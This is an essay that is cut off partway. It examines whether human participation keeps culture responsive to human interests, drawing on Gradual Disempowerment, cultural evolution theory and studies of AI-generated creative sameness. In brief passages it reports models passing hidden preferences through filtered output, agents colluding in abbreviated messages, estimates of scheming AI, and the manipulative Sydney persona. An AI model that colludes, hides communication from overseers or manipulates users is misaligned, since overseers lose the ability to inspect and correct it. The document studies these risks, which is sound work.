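# Human participation as the mechanism that keeps culture responsive to human interests

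## What it means for people to take part in culture, and for culture to serve them

Culture consists of the beliefs, practices, values, art and media that people acquire from others rather than inherit genetically. Many people assume that culture serves human beings because human beings create it, pass it on and judge it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the strongest recent statement of this idea. It warns that the link between culture and human interests weakens as AI takes over those roles. Whether the idea is true depends a good deal on what "take part" and "serve" mean, and both terms are hard to define.

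A lullaby is a simple example of how people take part in culture. Somebody once made up the tune and the words, perhaps by altering an older song. A grandmother sang it to her daughter, who now sings it to her own baby. The mother also judges the songs she knows, keeping those that send the baby to sleep and dropping the rest. One person can alter, pass on and judge a song in a single evening without noticing. *Song Transmission as a Formal Cultural Practice* describes adults who draw on a memorised repertoire and follow mostly unconscious norms, and it places this informal singing before institutional singing, both in a child's life and in history.

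The Northern Aché, an Indigenous people in Paraguay, are evidence that the need to soothe babies does not guarantee that a culture will have lullabies. The anthropologists Manvir Singh and Kim Hill drew on 43 years of research among them and, as UC Davis' *Study suggests dance and lullabies aren’t universal human behaviors* reports, know of no anthropologist who has observed dancing or infant-directed song there. An absence is hard to prove, but someone would probably have observed lullabies in that time if the Aché sang them. Aché parents still calm fussy infants with playful speech and funny faces, and in ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025), Singh says that they would presumably find lullabies useful. The researchers think the Aché once sang lullabies and lost the practice. If so, the need for lullabies neither preserved the practice nor brought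 it back.

### Variation, transmission and selection

Each household's version of a lullaby is a cultural variant, which is one version of a belief, practice or work that competes with others for attention, memory and use. The idea comes from the study of cultural evolution, particularly the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) traces the field's "standard model" to their 1985 work. Broadly, they hold that culture changes somewhat as species do, because some variants spread and others die out.

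*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines the theory's three processes. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population. Transmission is the passing of cultural information from one individual to another, for instance by observation or teaching. Selection occurs when some traits become more common and others rarer because people adopt them at different rates. Traits can also become more or less common by chance, which biologists and students of culture both call drift.

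These processes correspond roughly to the three human roles. Creation supplies variation, people who pass things on carry out transmission, and judgement drives selection. The fit is loose, though. A daughter who misremembers the second verse has created a new variant while only trying to pass on the old one. Cultural attraction theory, a rival school that Jansson describes, makes a great deal of this: people rebuild what they hear, and the results drift towards certain stable forms. (Regular tendencies in what people remember and retell go by the name of transmission biases.)

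Selection also depends on more than people's judgement. A lullaby can disappear because its last singer dies, without anyone having rejected it. Brinkmann and colleagues note that the stability of a practice depends heavily on how many people share it and on whether they teach it or just let others watch. So whether a song spreads or disappears is weak evidence of whether people thought it was good.

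Jansson adds that cultural traits depend on one another, so people rarely judge them one at a time. Until 1967, Swedes drove on the left in cars with the steering wheel on the left, mostly imports built for countries that drove on the right. The mismatch made overtaking less safe, and Jansson suggests that it was part of the reason for Sweden's switch to driving on the right. A lullaby is likewise tied to a language and often to a grandmother living in the house. A family that moves to a city may lose the song without ever having considered whether to keep it.

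### Machines in all three processes

Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines mediate or generate, and argue that machines now take part in cultural variation, transmission and selection all at once. They focus mainly on recommender systems and large language models. A recommender system is software that decides which items each user of a platform sees, usually by predicting engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. It may use a customer's own history, showing other running gear to someone who bought running shoes. It may also compare users, so that if two people have liked the same films and music, it offers one of them a book that the other enjoyed. A large language model, such as ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large bodies of text to produce and interpret language.

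Their best evidence on variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and in the second game it played a move that it had given a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Human play improved very little between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly. Some of the new human moves resembled neither earlier human play nor the program's, so the programs seem to have prompted people to invent moves of their own. However, the researchers measured the quality of human moves with a variant of AlphaGo Zero, a program from the same family.

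As examples of cultural transmission, Brinkmann and colleagues cite chatbots that answer and explain much as a teacher would, and language models used to revive languages close to extinction. They also see a danger for small languages, which models represent poorly because there is little text to learn from. Speakers who use a model to polish their writing may gradually degrade the language.

Selection happens at several levels in their scheme. Recommender systems affect what people learn and from whom. Machines and people compete for the same work. People also select among machines, by choosing one product over another or by rating a model's answers during training. This matters because it leaves people a form of judgement even where machines create culture and pass it on.

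The paper offers a framework more than a finding. It calls its table of likely effects "tentative conjectures" and lists as an open problem how much of cultural change can be attributed to algorithms. Two experiments, one from before the paper and one from after it, add some evidence. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes a 2022 study in which people copied better but unintuitive solutions from an AI system, but later learners dropped them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann et al., 2025) reports that human populations can keep such discoveries under certain conditions, including that people can learn them without too much difficulty and recognise their advantage.

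Much of the work of 2026 restates the 2023 picture with more confidence. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture", but Joel Leibo and Iyad Rahwan helped to write both papers, so the agreement counts for less than it might. *Social Physics* (2026) stresses the loop by which models learn from human archives and produce material that later models learn from. *Technohybridism* (2026) is more cautious and treats machine-made language as one input among others, which people and institutions still select. (Some authors use the phrase differently: in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), "machine culture" means regularities in the behaviour of models themselves.)

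Transmission from machine to machine looks new. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed a preference to another through unrelated output, such as sequences of numbers, even after aggressive filtering to remove any reference to the preference. They also cite the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents found one another, set up a message board and colluded in abbreviated messages. Brinkmann and colleagues had already expected machines to learn from machine-made content, but the newer cases add exchanges that people may be unable to read. It is debatable whether a preference hidden in a string of numbers is culture. If culture is what people acquire from others, such a preference becomes culture only when it reaches people.

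### Three meanings of "serving people"

Saying that culture serves people can mean three things. It can mean that something in the culture satisfies their present preferences, as when a mother wants quiet and a lullaby brings it. It can also mean that it advances their interests, which are what is good for them whether or not they want it. A baby may benefit from hearing its parents' language in a lullaby, for example, even though it has no preference about this. Finally, it can mean that the culture as a whole is responsive, so that it changes in people's favour when it harms their interests or when their needs change.

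Shaw and Oenning da Silva (2023), in *One size (doesn’t) fit all*, describe a case of the last kind on the upper Rio Negro, in the Brazilian Amazon. They made films about traditional child-rearing with indigenous midwives, shamans and educators, and groups of parents and grandparents met to watch and discuss them. After the film on nutrition, one group in the town of São Gabriel lamented that industrial food had replaced the varied diet of the villages. The head of procurement for the local school cafeterias, who was in the room, looked up the federal rules, found that they favoured local and organic producers, and taught indigenous cooperatives how to apply for contracts. A group of Tuyuka growers won one, and the town's children now eat manioc porridge and local fruit instead of crackers and pasta.

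People noticed a harm, and one of them was able to act. Nobody knows whether the children are healthier, because pandemic school closures made the effect hard to measure. The account also comes from people who ran the project, so it should be read with caution, as should their figure that 91% of interviewed participants afterwards sang, told stories and spoke indigenous languages more with their children. But the lunches did change, and that did not require anyone to have had the right food policy from the start.

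People's present preferences are a poor guide to whether culture serves them. A family can want packaged food, buy it and be worse off for it. The gap is wider on platforms, because a recommender system usually tracks engagement, which Brinkmann and colleagues warn may diverge even from what users prefer, let alone from their welfare. Culture also shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, so people may want what it supplies only because it taught them to. And even if people are satisfied today, culture may not keep serving them when circumstances change.

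People's interests are what ultimately matter, but people disagree about what those interests are, and a culture may serve them by luck, with no way to correct itself when it stops doing so. Responsiveness is easier to examine, because we can check whether people notice harms and whether those who do have the means and motive to change anything. Deciding what counts as a harm still requires some view of what is good for people, but we can start with the clearer cases and leave the rest open to argument. Whether human participation protects people is mainly a question about whether it keeps culture responsive.

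At one of the film evenings, a Baniwa grandmother said she trusted the shaman with illnesses that come from the evil eye and the hospital with a broken leg. For everything in between, she asked, "how do I decide what works?" The group concluded that everyone should keep talking and evaluating, case by case.

### Taking part, owning, being consulted and consuming

People take part in culture when they create it, pass it on or judge it. Owning it is not enough, since a company's shareholders could hold the rights to a thousand lullabies and never sing one. Owners do take part when they use their position to steer what gets made, but collecting income from songs doesn't change the songs. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people stay wealthy through capital ownership or state payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks, and the same could happen with culture.

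Consultation comes closer to participation. Brinkmann and colleagues hope for "society-in-the-loop" control of machine culture, and they mention letting people vote on rival algorithms and using language models to summarise public opinion. People who are consulted are exercising judgement if their answers are binding, but they are just filling in a survey if someone else frames the questions and can ignore the replies.

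Consuming is the hardest to classify. Every play of a recorded lullaby can feed a recommender system, so listeners can affect selection even if they haven't decided anything. It seems reasonable to count listening as judgement only where a listener could refuse the song and refusing would make a difference. The Rio Negro audiences went well beyond that, treating the films as unfinished and telling the makers which midwife or shaman to interview next, until the makers joked about releasing version 2.1 or 3.2. In the village of Balaio, people recorded dozens of hours of interviews with an old shaman before he died in 2020. The recordings preserved his knowledge, and his daughter and granddaughters went further by founding a school of indigenous medicine where people teach it.

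The premise is that culture stays responsive to human interests because it depends on people to create it, pass it on and judge it. If machines take over those roles, culture becomes less responsive, even if people still own it, answer questions about it and enjoy it.

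## The argument that dependence on people keeps culture in line with their interests

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why dependence on people should keep culture in line with their interests. Practices that help people tend to spread, practices that ruin people lose the followers who keep them going, and people change their culture on purpose. AI could weaken all of this at once. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

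1. Beliefs, practices, values and works are cultural variants that compete with one another, and culture consists of those that have spread and lasted.
2. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts in order to spread and last.
3. Variants that benefit their hosts have therefore often spread more successfully, because they helped the host communities to survive and flourish.
4. Harmful variants spread too, but a community that was badly damaged by its own culture tended to lose out to rival communities, and the harmful variants usually vanished with it.
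5. People also steer culture deliberately, through what they produce, moderate, criticise, teach and promote.
6. AI could gradually replace human thinking in every role that it plays in the evolution of culture, which no earlier technology could do.
7. If that happens, these protections weaken, and culture may drift away from human interests.

Kulveit and colleagues call the guardrail against harmful culture "far from perfect" and accept that ideologies have regularly grown and lasted while making people worse off. They also think it is hard to appreciate how far culture's dependence on people has kept it compatible with human life, because nobody has seen a culture without that dependence. This may well explain why people overlook the effect, but it also means nobody can measure the effect by comparison.

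The paper shifts somewhat between treating culture as in line with people's interests and treating it as in line with their preferences. It defines alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, but its discussion of culture is mostly about welfare. The abstract of the conference version, *Position* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, has "human preferences" where the earlier version has "human interests". The difference matters because culture shapes preferences, as Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote to the earlier version. Their example is the modern Western belief that individuality and freedom are central to a good life, which many cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible through most of history. They reply that one can still study how cultural patterns affect welfare. That seems right, but then the argument has to be about interests,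 and people's liking for their culture does little to support it.

### Benefit and survival

Some cultural variants spread because they help people. The paper's examples are recipes, craft skills, currency and ways of settling conflicts. Variants can also spread by exploiting a psychological weakness or by coercion. Kulveit and colleagues compare the two kinds of success to mutualism and parasitism in biology. A parasite depends on its host as completely as a helpful organism does, but its dependence only requires the host to stay alive for a while.

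Kulveit and colleagues give a good example of this, although they use it for another purpose. They warn that people in an economy run by AI might resemble cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by a system they neither understand nor influence. But an industrial farm depends entirely on its cattle. That dependence keeps them alive until slaughter but does very little for their welfare, because they cannot bargain, leave or do the job badly on purpose.

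David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, wrote in a later discussion that bureaucracies and corporations have had to keep "some humans happy and healthy enough to actually run them". He thinks this need tends to give the people involved some bargaining power, though it sets no exact limit on how far these institutions can disempower people. Dependence therefore seems to bring benefits where an institution or practice needs willing and capable people. It mainly protects those whose cooperation is necessary, which may be why a custom such as foot-binding could last for centuries even though it crippled girls.

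Kulveit and colleagues also have a more modest argument. Natural selection often supports animal welfare without aiming at it, since healthy, well-fed animals leave more offspring and the pleasure of company encourages cooperation. Culture might support human welfare in the same way. But the features they list as examples include pain, which helps animals survive by hurting them. A useful practice can also disappear, as lullabies probably did among the Northern Aché. So culture's dependence on people gives some reason to expect that it will be good for them on average, but is weak evidence that any particular practice is.

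### The limit on harm

The paper contains two versions of the claim that dependence limits harm. In the first, communities with ruinous cultures lose out to other communities. This is group selection, in which a practice becomes more common because groups that have it outlast or absorb groups that lack it. In the second, which Kulveit and colleagues use when they discuss anti-human ideologies, an ideology needs enough living supporters to maintain it. That need would limit harm even if the world had only one community.

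Group selection is slow, and researchers dispute how strong it is. Groups must stay culturally different while people move, marry and copy one another across the boundaries. Groups must also fail fairly often, but most communities last much longer than the practices within them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Boyd and Richerson, who are among the main proponents of the idea. Even if Boyd and Richerson are right, group selection favors whatever helps a group outcompete others, so a culture that makes its members miserable but good at fighting may do well. The process also comes too late for the people in the community that fails. If most of the world came to share one culture, few rivals would be left to replace it.

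The limit on harm, as Kulveit and colleagues first state it, depends almost entirely on group selection. The claim that helpful variants spread better depends on it partly. Kulveit and colleagues explain that spread by the success of host communities, but people can also copy a neighbour whose methods work, without any community collapsing. The claim that people deliberately steer culture does not need group selection. A reader who rejects group selection can therefore keep much of the argument, but loses the main reason to think that competition has tested whole cultures for compatibility with human life.

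The other limit, the need for living supporters, is loose, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each follower of a practice wins over *b* new followers a year and remains a follower for *L* years. The practice keeps up its numbers as long as *b* × *L* is at least 1 and there are still people to recruit. If people follow a custom for 40 years, each has to win over only one person in that time. A cult that kills its members after two years can also persist if each member recruits one person in those two years. A deadly practice can therefore last if it spreads quickly, and this limit does not constrain a practice that causes misery without shortening lives or discouraging recruits.

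The limit on harm depends on people carrying the practice, regardless of who invented it. If an AI system wrote an ideology that only people could follow and spread, it would face the same limit as one written by a person. The limit fails when machines take over the carrying, and Kulveit and colleagues say much the same about ideologies whose spread would depend on AI instead of people.

Their early example of a variant that suits machines is Sydney, a personality that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023. It was volatile, defensive about its identity and at times manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the resulting text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, also behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But the personality spread mostly through people, since users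 coaxed it out and journalists made it famous. Companies now usually modify their models to keep it from appearing. The case is decent evidence that machines can preserve and reproduce a cultural pattern, but only weak evidence that they can spread one without people.

### Deliberate steering

People can change a bad practice much faster than communities rise and fall, but only if they notice the harm and can act. Kulveit and colleagues say that society became aware of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media slowly and painfully. They fear that AI will produce and refine harmful variants faster than people can learn to resist them.

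Another difficulty is that people judge culture by standards they got from it. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, takes this further than Kulveit and colleagues do and calls cultural disempowerment self-concealing. People notice when they lose their jobs, but if their values drift they may feel only that they now want different things. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, elections and public consultations are not enough, because they rely on people recognising the problem. This is plausible as a warning but too strong as a general rule. People do criticise the cultures that brought them up, and a great many noticed the harm done by social media algorithms, which is the precedent Sahoo relies on most.

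It is less obvious that steering relies on dependence, since a parliament can restrict machine-made broadcasts without making any itself. But dependence gives people the chance to refuse. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the authors remarks that a bureaucracy which runs on people can do only what "humans are willing to execute". Similarly, a campaign of hateful songs needs people to write, sing and broadcast them, and some will refuse. If machines did those jobs, nobody could refuse to do them. Laws, schools and critics could still resist the campaign, but only if the people behind them kept some power.

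### Whether some people keep power

AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger think some people would keep it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* who agrees with them writes that the two researchers consider gradual disempowerment a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself".

In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Roger expects that developers will be able to prevent egregious lying and tampering by AI systems if they want to, that societies will not give AI systems strong property rights before they can trust them, and that no war will break out in which risking humanity's destruction looks like a good idea. Under these conditions, the owners of AI systems remain human and can redirect them, and politicians can see when a policy has obviously terrible results. Roger is not very confident of the first condition, putting perhaps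 20% on AI systems that scheme and perhaps 10% on systems that lie or tamper despite some effort to prevent it. He also expects that better-made media will not favour any particular message very strongly, so he sees no reason for them to push culture towards human disempowerment.

Greenblatt argues from self-interest. If developers can cheaply make an AI system do what its user intends, people can have AI representatives that look after their share of power. They can at least ask for advice before accepting an arrangement that might leave them powerless. Shareholders, board members and officials all want to keep their power, and he expects some of them to succeed. He worries more that a few people will use AI to take power from everyone else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a similar view and includes a guess that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme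 concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Duvenaud grants that Greenblatt's objection is obvious and that the paper did not directly address it. He replies that even faithful representatives may fail to solve collective problems, though he is not certain of this. He imagines monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a city and have honest human representatives. The representatives are worse at creating wealth than other people in the city, so they gradually lose influence. Governments and companies keep bidding for the land or taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent.

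Other replies concern who controls AI in the first place. One author argues that organisations will develop and deploy most AI systems, so the systems will serve organisations, which are less in line with human interests than they look. Leaders are not much of a safeguard, on this view, because a chief executive or prime minister gets money and status from an institution and in return largely does what it requires. To Roger's point about lying, an author answers that a good deal of mass manipulation works by ruthless optimisation and needs no outright lies. (To his point that people could still choose what culture to consume, the same author answers that he does not see how this would help.)

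In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another author offers a simple model of competition. Two teams of people and AI systems start with the people in charge, and each team decides whether its people should stay in charge for the next week. Whichever team has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but requires that its people be certain to stay in charge. The author predicts that team A will survive but that its people will no longer be in charge.

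Greenblatt asks why only one team can survive, and he changes the model. Two AI companies now race, and the careful one starts at a random point between three months behind and three months ahead. If AI systems already do what people intend, caution barely slows the careful company, and it wins nearly half the time. If they don't, he assumes that the company spends a month on safety work, which succeeds half the time. The company then wins only if the work succeeds and it began more than a month ahead, which has a 2 in 6 chance. Its overall chance is therefore 1 in 6, which is about a third of what it was but far from zero.

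The disagreement is largely about whether caution weakens a team once or continually. If keeping people in charge reduces a team's power by 1% every week, the team has about 59% of the power of an otherwise equal rival after a year, and about 7% after five years. If it reduces the team's power by 10% once, the team stays at 90%. Neither side has evidence that settles which is closer to the truth. But at least some forms of human supervision probably slow a team down continually, because a person needs time to check each decision.

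Culture fits the two-team model poorly, because a publisher or a musical tradition can survive with a small share of people's attention. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe a future in which human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare it to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have more elaborate traditional art and more widely distributed knowledge than before, but little influence within modern states. Team B might therefore survive the competition with a small, loyal audience.

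Greenblatt and Roger give good reasons to doubt that all of humanity would lose power in this way, but their objection is much less reassuring about culture. If a few owners decided what machines create, spread and reward, the judges of culture would still be human, but culture would respond to those few. Everyone else might have as little bargaining power as the subjects of a ruler funded by oil revenue.

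### Removing one role at a time

The argument treats human participation as a whole, which leaves open what would happen if people lost only one of their roles. Suppose the culture in question is advice on getting babies to sleep, and some of it is bad for the babies.

If machines replaced only the creators, they would devise every new method, and parents would still tell one another about methods and decide which to use. A ruinous method would still run out of followers, and parents could still drop anything that hurt their children. But they would have no way to devise a remedy for a problem the machines overlooked, even if they rejected every method on offer. Parents who can judge ten methods a year may also be unable to judge ten thousand. Most of the protection remains if the methods are varied and arrive slowly enough for people to judge them.

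If machines replaced people only as transmitters, people would still devise the methods and choose among them at home, but machines would do all the storing and telling. A harmful method would no longer die out with its followers, because the machines could keep offering it to new parents regardless of how many followers were left or how long they lasted. Each parent could still refuse the method, but the refusal would protect other families only if the machines passed on the warning. People would still have their individual judgement, but no reliable way to pool it. One clear gain would be that good methods could survive a generation that forgot them.

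If machines replaced only the judges, people would still devise methods and pass them on, but machines would decide which methods families adopt and which inventors are rewarded. A father who saw that a method was hurting his baby could describe a better one but could not choose it. Inventors would learn to cater to the machines' criteria, as social media creators already cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. The methods would still need living people to pass them on, so there would be some limit on harm, but only once the harm was bad enough to reduce the number of those people. The machines might judge well, perhaps better than parents do, but if they judged badly, people could not correct them until the damage was very great.

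These cases suggest that judgement does the most to keep culture responsive, and that human transmission matters most for limiting how harmful culture can become. Creation seems to matter mainly because it supplies alternatives. But the cases are artificial. A mother who changes a lullaby because her baby dislikes it is creating and judging at once, so machines could hardly take over all her creating without taking over some of her judging.

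### An index of human influence

Sahoo proposes to measure how much influence people have over culture with a Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

Index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

The weights add up to 1. Production is the share of people's attention that goes to works AI did not generate, with some fields of culture counting for more than others. Selection is the share of decisions about what to distribute that people make or meaningfully oversee, with larger channels counting for more. Participation is the share of their interaction time that people spend with other people rather than AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-generated culture with that of the human culture around it, and the score reaches 1 when AI output is at least as varied.

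Sahoo would have citizen assemblies in each jurisdiction, with members chosen by lottery from different cultural communities, set the weights. There is a democratic case for this, but it means the index does not establish which human role matters most. Suppose people in one country create little (0.2 for production) but control most distribution (0.9 for selection), and in another country the scores are reversed. If the countries are otherwise alike and all weights are equal, they get the same total. If selection has a weight of 0.4 and production 0.1, these two scores contribute 0.38 to the first country's total and 0.17 to the second's. Swapping the two weights reverses the ranking. Sahoo calls the replacement of people as one another's conversation partners the most profound of the changes, but does not give participation a larger weight for that reason.

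Adding the scores also assumes that strength in one role can offset weakness in another. The removal cases give some reason to doubt this, because extensive human creation would not help parents who had no say in which advice they followed. A separate problem is that the selection score counts human oversight as meaningful only if people override the algorithm often enough, so an editor who checked every recommendation and found nearly all of them good might count as absent. Sahoo's workshop paper reports no measured values for any country, so nobody yet knows how the index would behave in practice.

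## What human creators contribute

Human creators give people more alternatives to choose from, and they may also contribute in ways that are harder to count. A mother who makes up a lullaby knows what it is like to be awake at four in the morning with a crying baby. She decides that the song is for soothing the baby and not for selling formula milk, and she can refuse if somebody asks her for a jingle. A language model has learned from a vast number of human songs and stories, so it might supply some of this too, perhaps better than she can.

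### Variety

Variety matters because judges can select only from what exists. Suppose the old ways of settling babies stop working, and any new method has a 5% chance of solving the problem. If 20 people each devise a method independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the 20 methods are versions of one idea, the chance stays near 5%. Better inventors only partly make up for the lost variety, since three independent ideas with a 10% chance each give about a 27% chance of success. People's ideas are never fully independent, so the real advantage of numbers is smaller. Still, a culture that loses variety could become worse at correcting itself even if its average work improves.

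In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some writers could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, some could ask for up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people judged the stories without knowing who had had help. Stories by writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those by unaided writers and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly that the story suited its audience and could become a book. The least creative writers gained the most.

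But the stories by writers with access to AI were more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts, with similar numbers for similar content. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by less than one point, but the unaided stories covered a range of only about eight points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI but the stories as a group become less varied.

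In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared stories made entirely by people with stories made entirely by AI. Each story passed through a chain of six contributors. The first planned it, the second drafted it, and the other four took turns reviewing and revising it over two rounds. Across this experiment and a second one that mixed people with AI, 333 people took part and the chains produced 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. Another 227 people rated the stories out of 7 without knowing how each was made. The all-AI chains averaged 5.10 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for the all-human chains. The human stories were more diverse, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.19 for the AI stories, where diversity is one minus a story's average similarity to others from the same prompt.

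People and AI also edited differently. Li and colleagues had an AI model label every change in these chains, and it classed 44% of the AI contributors' changes as rewording. People more often dropped part of a story or turned it into something else. One human chain began with a draft about a young man asleep on a bench, which had little to do with the prompt. The next person turned the scene into an AI waking to consciousness, and the creativity score rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Two AI chains that started from the same prompt both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

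The AI in every chain was GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, at a setting that limits randomness. When the researchers allowed more randomness or gave the model different personas, its stories became more varied, but still less varied than the human ones. The writers and raters were not professionals, and the stories were short. The researchers dropped 40 of the 467 stories they collected, including several versions of a dragon tale they suspected people had taken from elsewhere. This was reasonable, but dropping repeated stories makes the human ones look more varied.

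### Newer models

The difference has persisted across several generations of models. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) gave 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur stories to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They then tested which of two stories was closer in plot to a third. When the choice was between a human story and a model's story, the human story was closer only 9% to 17% of the time if a model had written the third story, and only 31% of the time if a person had. Human stories differed so much from one another that a model's rather average story was usually closer to a given human story than another human story was.

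Software made nearly all these comparisons, but it agreed with human judges on 82% of a sample. The comparisons weren't quite even, because each human story had at least 100 upvotes from readers, while the models' stories were unfiltered. Thennal D K and Hatzel also told the models to write something as different as possible from all the earlier stories, but this helped only a little.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) gives good evidence that a model need not inherit the variety of the human work it learns from. Four current models wrote 20,000 stories, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, which included characters' names, places and professions. Only about 4% of the stories in one model's later training material contained any of those words, so the models did not simply copy what was common in their training data.

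Post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, may cause the sameness in AI fiction. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) argues that it compresses the fiction's themes, emotions and styles. Thennal D K and Hatzel likewise found more sameness in the later stages of one model's post-training than after the first, although they also cite research in which post-training made text more novel. If post-training is the cause, developers could change it, and the sameness would reflect today's products more than machines in general.

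The sameness extends beyond fiction. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models for more inventive solutions to practical briefs. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still produced similar ideas, which leaned heavily towards digital technology.

Some of the best-known evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". In their main example, 25 models asked for a metaphor involving time mostly called it a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 such metaphors from 15 models for *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in only 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated. But Jiang and colleagues never collected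 human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

Schaeffer and colleagues also question the measure. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as convergent if their embedding similarity was above 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas also exceed that threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison with answers to unrelated prompts suggested.

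The writing chains and the Reddit comparison both used human stories written to the same prompts, so the lack of human answers does not affect them. The doubt about embeddings still applies to the writing chains, because two stories can have similar embeddings but different plots. Models seem to produce less varied short fiction than groups of people do, but it is unclear how much less. Better prompts help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise.

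(Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors too, in a small pilot. They gave up on using them because they suspected that most of the submissions came from AI.)

### What variety can and cannot do

Variety can help a group find something better, at least in a game. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), players looked for a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw a score for how close it was in meaning. There were ten rounds of ten guesses, and the best guess from each round went to the next player as a hint. Groups were made up of people, copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or both.

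The mixed groups had the highest average best score per round, 87.8, and the AI-only groups had the lowest, 65.3. In the AI-only groups, 37% of the words in a game were distinct, compared with 58% in the mixed groups. The AI agents nearly always stayed close to the hint, however poor it was. When the word was "compass", for example, their guesses clustered around musical instruments. People more often tried something else when the hint had a low score. Combining Gemini with GPT-5.1 raised the score to 72.8, so some of the benefit may come from mixing any two kinds of player. The human groups also caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds. Several of the same researchers ran the writing chains, so the two studies are not fully independent.

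More variety did not always help. People who played all ten rounds alone made the most varied guesses, with 86% of their words different, but they did worse than people who built on one another's best guesses. Setting the AI to be more random made its guesses slightly more varied but no better. Everyone also learned immediately whether a guess was an improvement, whereas nobody gets such a score for a lullaby or a political idea.

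Variety alone doesn't show that culture serves anyone. A casino may offer a thousand different slot machines, all designed to keep people losing money. In the writing chains, the human stories were more varied but got lower ratings, so a reader who wanted one good story would have done better with an AI story. Variety improves the chance that something better is on offer, but people still have to recognise it and be able to choose it.

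### First-hand knowledge

People can also draw on their own experiences. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people for metaphors about their own lives: their most boring class, the most disgusting thing they had eaten or drunk, the worst film or show they had seen and the messiest room they had lived in. Some wrote unaided, some received ideas from GPT-4o, and some made up their own metaphor and let the model suggest how to explain it. Receiving ideas made the metaphors more alike. Metaphors from people who only had help with the explanation were about as varied as those written unaided, though the wording of their explanations became more similar in style.

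Dong and Yakura then tried to replace each writer with a model, giving it a persona based on the writer's real age, education, native language, income, politics and other details. Metaphors from the best of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, were 75.3% as diverse as the unaided writers'. Every set of simulated metaphors was less varied than every human set, including those by people who had taken ideas from AI. Having the personas answer in the writers' native languages narrowed the gap but did not close it. At the highest randomness setting, one older model's metaphors became even more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

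This is only indirect evidence about first-hand knowledge. The personas had the writers' ages and incomes but not their memories of a bad meal, so the experiment cannot separate a lack of memories from a lack of imagination. No one checked whether a metaphor was true to the experience. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

AI can spread first-hand knowledge very well, but it depends on people as the source. This is a weakness when an experience is new. The parents and grandparents on the upper Rio Negro could see that diets had changed without waiting for anyone to write about it. A model could learn of such a change from its users or from later texts, but only after somebody had lived through it and told others. For common experiences, second-hand knowledge may be good enough. A songwriter without children can write a decent lullaby after talking to parents, and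 a model has learned from more accounts of sleepless nights than any songwriter could read.

### What a work is for

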